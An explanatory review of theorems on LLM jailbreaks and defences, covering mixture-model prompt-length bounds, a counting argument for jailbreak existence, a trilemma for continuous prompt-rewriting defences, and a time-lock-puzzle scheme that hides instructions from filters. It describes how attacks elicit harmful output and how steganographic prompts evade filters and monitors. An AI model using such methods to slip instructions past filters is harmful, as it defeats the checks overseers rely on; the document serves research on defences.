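The theorem has two main assumptions. The first is that the ill-behaved part stays ill-behaved after every prompt, with an average score of at most $\gamma<0$ on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. The second is that the two parts stay distinguishable. However much text $P_-$ has already written, its next sentence must give on average more than $\beta$ nats of evidence that $P_-$ rather than $P_+$ wrote it. One nat multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

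1. Draw a prompt from $P_-$, one sentence at a time.
2. Each sentence raises the logarithm of the odds by at least $\beta$ on average.
3. The odds start at about $\alpha$, so they become even after about $\ln(1/\alpha)/\beta$ sentences.
4. With still more sentences, the model continues the text almost as $P_-$ would.

If the ill-behaved part has a weight of one in a million and each sentence gives 0.5 nats, the odds are even after $13.8/0.5\approx28$ sentences. Reducing the weight to one in a trillion only doubles this length. For an average score below $\gamma+\varepsilon$, the theorem gives a sufficient length of

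$$\frac1\beta\Big(\ln\frac1\alpha+\ln\frac1\varepsilon+\ln4\Big)$$

which is about 35 sentences for $\varepsilon=0.1$. Choosing the best of 100 answers adds only $\ln(100)/\beta$, or about nine sentences.

Wolf and colleagues also prove that most sufficiently long prompts drawn from $P_-$ work if the evidence per sentence does not vary too much. Failures are then common among such prompts, though not necessarily among the prompts users write. An attacker cannot draw from $P_-$ directly, so they need a substitute.

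Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of Llama 2 13B Chat to write disagreeable statements. When they prompted the original model with the copy's text, it began to show the same behaviour after about three sentences. Adding a standard safety instruction delayed this by about one sentence. They estimated $\beta$ at about 20 nats, roughly five times its value for the same kind of model before safety training. From this they conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to bring out. The copy is only a stand-in for a part of the model that nobody can extract, and disagreeable remarks are very different from help with a crime.

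### Is a safety-trained model such a mixture?

Any model can be split into a better and a worse part, but the theorem applies only if the worse part stays bad and distinguishable from the better one for as long as the text continues. For example, a model might write every sentence independently of the text before it and make one sentence in a million harmful. Harmful behaviour then has a non-zero probability, but no prompt can raise it. We could separate the texts that begin with a harmful sentence from all the others, but the two parts would be identical after the first sentence, so $\beta$ is zero. Wolf and colleagues' summary, that prompts can trigger any behaviour that has a non-zero probability, is therefore too broad without the theorem's assumptions.

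The mixture assumption also contains much of the conclusion. Since $P$ is never smaller than $\alpha P_-$,

$$\ln\frac{P_-(s)}{P(s)}\le\ln\frac1\alpha$$

for a text of any length. With $\alpha$ at one in a million, the evidence that $P_-$ wrote a text, and not the whole model, can never exceed 13.8 nats. Over a thousand sentences, that is less than 0.014 nats per sentence. To assume that such a part exists is already to assume that the model becomes almost indistinguishable from it in long texts.

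Experiments are needed to tell whether real models satisfy the assumption. The Llama 2 experiment is evidence that one model came close for one behaviour. But safety training could teach a model to refuse after a long run of hostile sentences, and then no part of the model would stay ill-behaved after that prompt.

The theorem covers a model with fixed parameters that responds without outside checks. It does not cover a separate classifier that stops harmful answers or a method that changes the model's internal activity during use. A strict limit on prompt length could in theory prevent the attack, but a limit of 28 sentences would rule out many ordinary uses.

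### Counting harmful and safe answers

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, divide the prompt instead of the model. Each prompt has a concept, such as a tutorial on making a cake, and a query, the way the user asks for it. The attacker can change the query but not the concept. Suppose a harmful concept has $n$ possible answers, $h$ of them harmful. The model gives each answer a probability, and an attack succeeds if the probabilities of the harmful answers add up to at least $p$.

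Su and colleagues assume that safety training can make harmful answers unlikely but does not make them impossible, and that nearly all the other possible answers are also relevant to the prompt. They also assume that by changing the query an attacker can move the answer probabilities a distance of up to $\varepsilon$ towards the harmful region. The probability that a jailbreak exists is then at least

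$$1-\gamma_s\Big(1-\Phi\big(a+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1}\big)\Big),\qquad a\approx\frac{h-1-(n-1)p}{\sqrt{(n-1)\,p\,(1-p)}}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative bell curve. The argument compares training with a random choice:

1. If all ways of dividing probability among the answers were equally likely, the harmful answers would usually get a share of about $h/n$. When this is well above $p$, few divisions are safe.
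2. A division within $\varepsilon$ of the harmful region is not safe either, because the attacker can push it over the edge. This leaves a share of at most about $1-\Phi(a+\varepsilon\sqrt{n-1})$.
3. Training favours some divisions over others. If it makes no safe division more than $\gamma_s$ times as likely as under the random choice, the chance of ending up out of the attacker's reach is at most $\gamma_s$ times that share.

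For example, let 71 of 1,001 possible answers be harmful and let $p$ be 5%. Then $a\approx2.9$, and only about 0.19% of divisions are safe even if the attacker cannot move the probabilities at all. If training makes safe divisions at most 100 times as likely as chance, a jailbreak exists with probability at least 81%. This lower bound falls to zero when the factor is about 540 instead of 100. Against an attacker with $\varepsilon=0.02$, the factor would have to be about nine times larger for the bound to reach zero.

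These factors are small compared with the change safety training is meant to produce. A model that puts nearly all its probability on a few refusals is extremely far from a random division. Su and colleagues reply that possible harmful answers far outnumber the safe ones that people can write for training. This imbalance matters in their formula because the formula uses a random division as its baseline, but a trained model can give one refusal more probability than a million harmful answers combined. The result therefore holds only if training does not concentrate probability enough on safe answers.

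The attacker's power is also an assumption here, whereas Wolf and colleagues derive it from the length of the prompt. The probability in the formula is over the models that training might produce, so an 81% chance that a jailbreak exists is compatible with a model that fails on very few prompts.

Su and colleagues used their analysis to improve training. The usual method penalises a model for moving away from its earlier answers, including its answers to harmful requests. For harmful requests only, they instead penalised the model for moving away from the answers its earlier version gave when the same request was preceded by an instruction to follow ethical standards. The average attack success rate fell from 42.0% to 37.0% on HarmBench's requests and from 28.4% to 20.9% on another set. General helpfulness scored 6.6 out of 10, compared with 6.8 under the usual method. The gain is modest,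 but it shows that training can make jailbreaks less frequent even when a theorem proves they are unavoidable.

### Rewriting prompts continuously

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study defences that rewrite a prompt before the model receives it. Let $f(x)$ be a score for how harmful the model's response to prompt $x$ is, and call a prompt safe if $f(x)<\tau$. A defence $D$ turns each prompt into another prompt. Ideally, it would have three properties:

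- It is continuous, so similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It leaves safe prompts alone, so $D(x)=x$ whenever $f(x)<\tau$.
- It is complete, so $f(D(x))<\tau$ for every prompt.

No defence can have all three if the score is continuous, the space of prompts is connected (all in one piece), and some prompts are safe while others have scores above $\tau$. The proof also needs the mild technical condition that any two different points have non-overlapping neighbourhoods.

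1. The prompts that $D$ leaves unchanged form a closed set because $D$ is continuous. A closed set includes every point that its members approach.
2. This set contains all the safe prompts, so it also contains every point that safe prompts approach.
3. The safe prompts form an open set, because a small enough change to a safe prompt keeps its score below $\tau$. In a connected space, only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe set is neither of these, so it is not closed, and safe prompts must approach some point $z$ that is not safe.
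4. The scores near $z$ include scores below $\tau$ as close to $f(z)$ as we like, so $f(z)$ is at most $\tau$. Since $z$ is not safe, $f(z)$ is at least $\tau$. Therefore $f(z)=\tau$ and $D(z)=z$.

Bhatt and colleagues checked their theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check step by step. This establishes that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that prompts and real defences satisfy those assumptions.

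The failure in this basic theorem can be harmless. Let the prompts be the numbers from 0 to 1, with $f(x)=x$ and $\tau=0.5$. The defence $D(x)=\min(x,0.5)$ is continuous and leaves safe prompts unchanged, and no rewritten prompt scores above 0.5. It is incomplete only because some rewritten prompts score exactly 0.5, and completeness requires every score to be strictly below 0.5. A developer who considers 0.5 dangerous can set the threshold at 0.4, but the defence will then change some acceptable prompts with scores between 0.4 and 0.5.

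### When prompts stay above the threshold

A stronger theorem gives conditions under which a whole region of prompts remains clearly unsafe. It adds a measure of distance between prompts and supposes that both the score and the defence have finite Lipschitz constants. Let $K$ be the Lipschitz constant of the defence, and let $\ell$ be the largest change in score per unit of distance that the defence moves a prompt. Since $D$ leaves $z$ in place, it can move a prompt $x$ by at most $(K+1)$ times the distance from $x$ to $z$. The score after the defence is therefore at least

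$$f(D(x))\ \ge\ f(x)-\ell(K+1)\,\text{dist}(x,z)$$

If $f(x)$ exceeds $\tau$ by more than the amount subtracted, the rewritten prompt is still unsafe. Such prompts exist if the score rises faster than $\ell(K+1)$ per unit of distance in some direction from $z$.

This steepness condition depends on the defence as well as the model. For $D(x)=\min(x,0.5)$, both $K$ and $\ell$ are 1, so the score would have to rise faster than 2 per unit. It rises at a rate of 1, so the condition fails. A defence that changes nothing has $\ell=0$ and meets the condition whenever the score rises at all from $z$, but the theorem is then trivial, because unsafe prompts that are left unchanged remain unsafe.

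Bhatt and colleagues tested this on GPT-3.5 Turbo. They arranged its responses on a grid by how indirectly the prompt asked for harmful content and how much it appealed to authority. Of the 82 cells with data, 66 were above the threshold. Their main continuous defence moved prompts almost at right angles to the direction in which harm fell fastest, so it could do little to reduce the scores. After the defence, 68 cells were unsafe, including the three that the theorem had predicted would stay unsafe.

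Other defences in the same experiment moved each cell a limited number of steps towards safety. The number of unsafe cells fell to 55 with a limit of one step, 3 with five and zero with eight. These defences were discontinuous, and the steepness condition failed for them too. The experiment fits the theorem, but it also shows that a defence that doesn't meet the theorem's conditions can work much better, at least on a small grid.

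Even the basic theorem does not apply if no prompt scores above the threshold. GPT-5 Mini's highest score in one test was exactly 0.50, so no prompts were unsafe at $\tau=0.5$. In another test of the same model at $\tau=0.3$, seven of 14 cells were unsafe.

### Defences that the trilemma leaves out

Dropping any one of the conditions makes a complete defence possible. In the example with numbers, a defence can leave every prompt below 0.5 unchanged and replace all others with 0. It jumps at 0.5, so it is not continuous, but every result is safe. Blocklists and classifiers that switch to a fixed refusal work in the same way. A defence that always sends the model the same harmless prompt would be complete and continuous, but useless.

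The theorem does not cover safety training, because safety training changes the model, and therefore the score $f$, instead of rewriting prompts. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude filters on answers, human review and multi-component systems that can reject a request. Their introduction lists classifiers that flag suspicious prompts among the defences with the structure they study, but a classifier that switches abruptly between yes and no is not continuous.

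Ordinary text does not fit the conditions well because it is discrete. Bhatt and colleagues point out that scores for a finite set of prompts can be extended to a continuous function on a connected space, such as a space of embeddings. The theorem then guarantees that any continuous defence on that space has a point at the threshold, but that point may not correspond to a real prompt.

They also prove a version for finite sets. If a defence leaves safe prompts alone and turns an unsafe prompt $u$ into a safe prompt $s$, then both $u$ and $s$ become $s$, so a complete defence must lose information. This is hardly a drawback, since the defence is supposed to discard the harmful part of a request. But developers who want a record of attacks must save the original prompts before the defence rewrites them.

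### Hiding instructions from a weaker filter

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter outside a model can miss instructions that the model can read. The main theorem concerns a filter that runs much faster than the model and cannot inspect its parameters or internal activity. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, the paper constructs an attacker and a model for which the filter cannot tell the attacker's prompts from the harmless ones.

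The construction uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but takes a set amount of computation to solve. A well-known version asks for

$$r^{2^{t}}\bmod m$$

where $m$ is the product of two large secret primes. Without the primes, the only known general method is to square $r$ and take the remainder $t$ times in a row, and extra computers do not help. Whoever made the puzzle knows the primes and can use a shortcut. With $t$ at one billion and a 2,048-bit $m$, a few thousand multiplications are enough.

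1. The attacker encrypts a harmful instruction with a key that is the solution to a puzzle. The result looks like random digits.
2. A program that writes harmless prompts makes random choices between words. The attacker uses the encrypted digits in place of those random choices, so the prompt reads like any other.
3. The constructed model recovers the digits from the wording, solves the puzzle and follows the instruction.
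4. A filter that reliably detected such prompts could distinguish the encrypted digits from random ones without doing the work needed to solve the puzzle. That would contradict the assumption that the puzzle is secure.

Ball and colleagues prove related results under other assumptions. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. A polynomial-time filter has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input.

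| Setting | Cryptographic assumption | Filters that fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model solves puzzles hidden in prompts | Time-lock puzzles exist | Prompt filters much faster than the model |
| The attacker and the model share a secret key | One-way functions exist | All polynomial-time prompt filters |
| The attacker knows the model's public key | Public-key encryption exists | All polynomial-time prompt filters |
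| The harm is hidden in the model's answers | Time-lock puzzles exist | Efficient answer filters, even slower than the model |

The result about filtering answers uses a specially constructed measure of harm, under which an answer counts as harmful if it hides a puzzle whose solution is harmful. Neither the model nor the filter can consult this measure during use. Ball and colleagues accept that filtering answers is easy when harmful answers are easy to recognise.

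All these theorems concern specially constructed models, and Ball and colleagues admit that the model in the main one may be contrived. The theorems do not show that an ordinary chatbot would decode such a prompt. The closest real parallel is the Base64 attack on GPT-4, which could get past a filter that cannot read Base64. The theorems are more relevant to someone using a model from an untrusted developer, who could have built in a hidden way to receive instructions. Ball and colleagues add that flaws that look artificial at first sometimes matter later. In 2016, an attacker used one such flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain to steal over $60 million.

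### Do the cryptographic assumptions still hold?

AI systems made several discoveries in cryptography in late 2026, but none published so far would overturn these theorems. The puzzle described above would fail if someone could quickly factor $m$. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November AI agents found cheaper attacks on RSA, an encryption method based on the same kind of number. The attacks affect old 1,024-bit keys, but keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure.

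The position became less certain in December, when the US National Security Agency called for a faster move to newer encryption after private warnings from AI companies (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*). The discoveries behind the warnings are still secret. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that common elliptic-curve systems are probably much weaker than people thought but that RSA might hold for now. Matthew Prince, head of the internet company Cloudflare, had been briefed and advised people to assume that both were affected. British officials saw no immediate threat.

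If RSA failed, the puzzle based on it would fail too, but Ball and colleagues point to newer time-lock puzzles based on lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. They also discuss proving their main theorem from time-lock puzzles in general. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) describes four papers on lattices that Anthropic published at the end of November. A review group of cryptographers found no new way for conventional computers to break widely used lattice-based encryption. The new quantum attack would take more than $2^{1000}$ steps even against the weakest settings of the current standards. According to *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* (Zvi, 2026), the secret findings are separate from these papers.

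The theorem about a shared secret key makes the weakest assumption, that some one-way function exists, so breaking one encryption method would not refute it. For a single hidden instruction, it doesn't need even that assumption, because the attacker and the model can share a random key as long as the message and use it only once.

### Filters that can see more

A safety-trained model may refuse a hidden instruction after decoding it, which is why Ball and colleagues conclude that judgment has to be part of the model. A filter as capable as the model could also decode the instruction, but it would need about as much compute and would itself have to be safe. Anthropic's probe avoids much of that extra compute by reading the protected model's internal activity. The main theorem assumes that a filter can't do this, so it doesn't rule out a probe that always detects decoded instructions, though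 nobody has shown that a probe would.

A defence could also reword every prompt thoroughly before passing it on, which might scramble a message hidden in the choice of words. Ball and colleagues' theorem on filters that edit prompts covers only edits that a watermark can survive. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that identifies a text as a particular model's work, and its design determines how much rewording it can survive.
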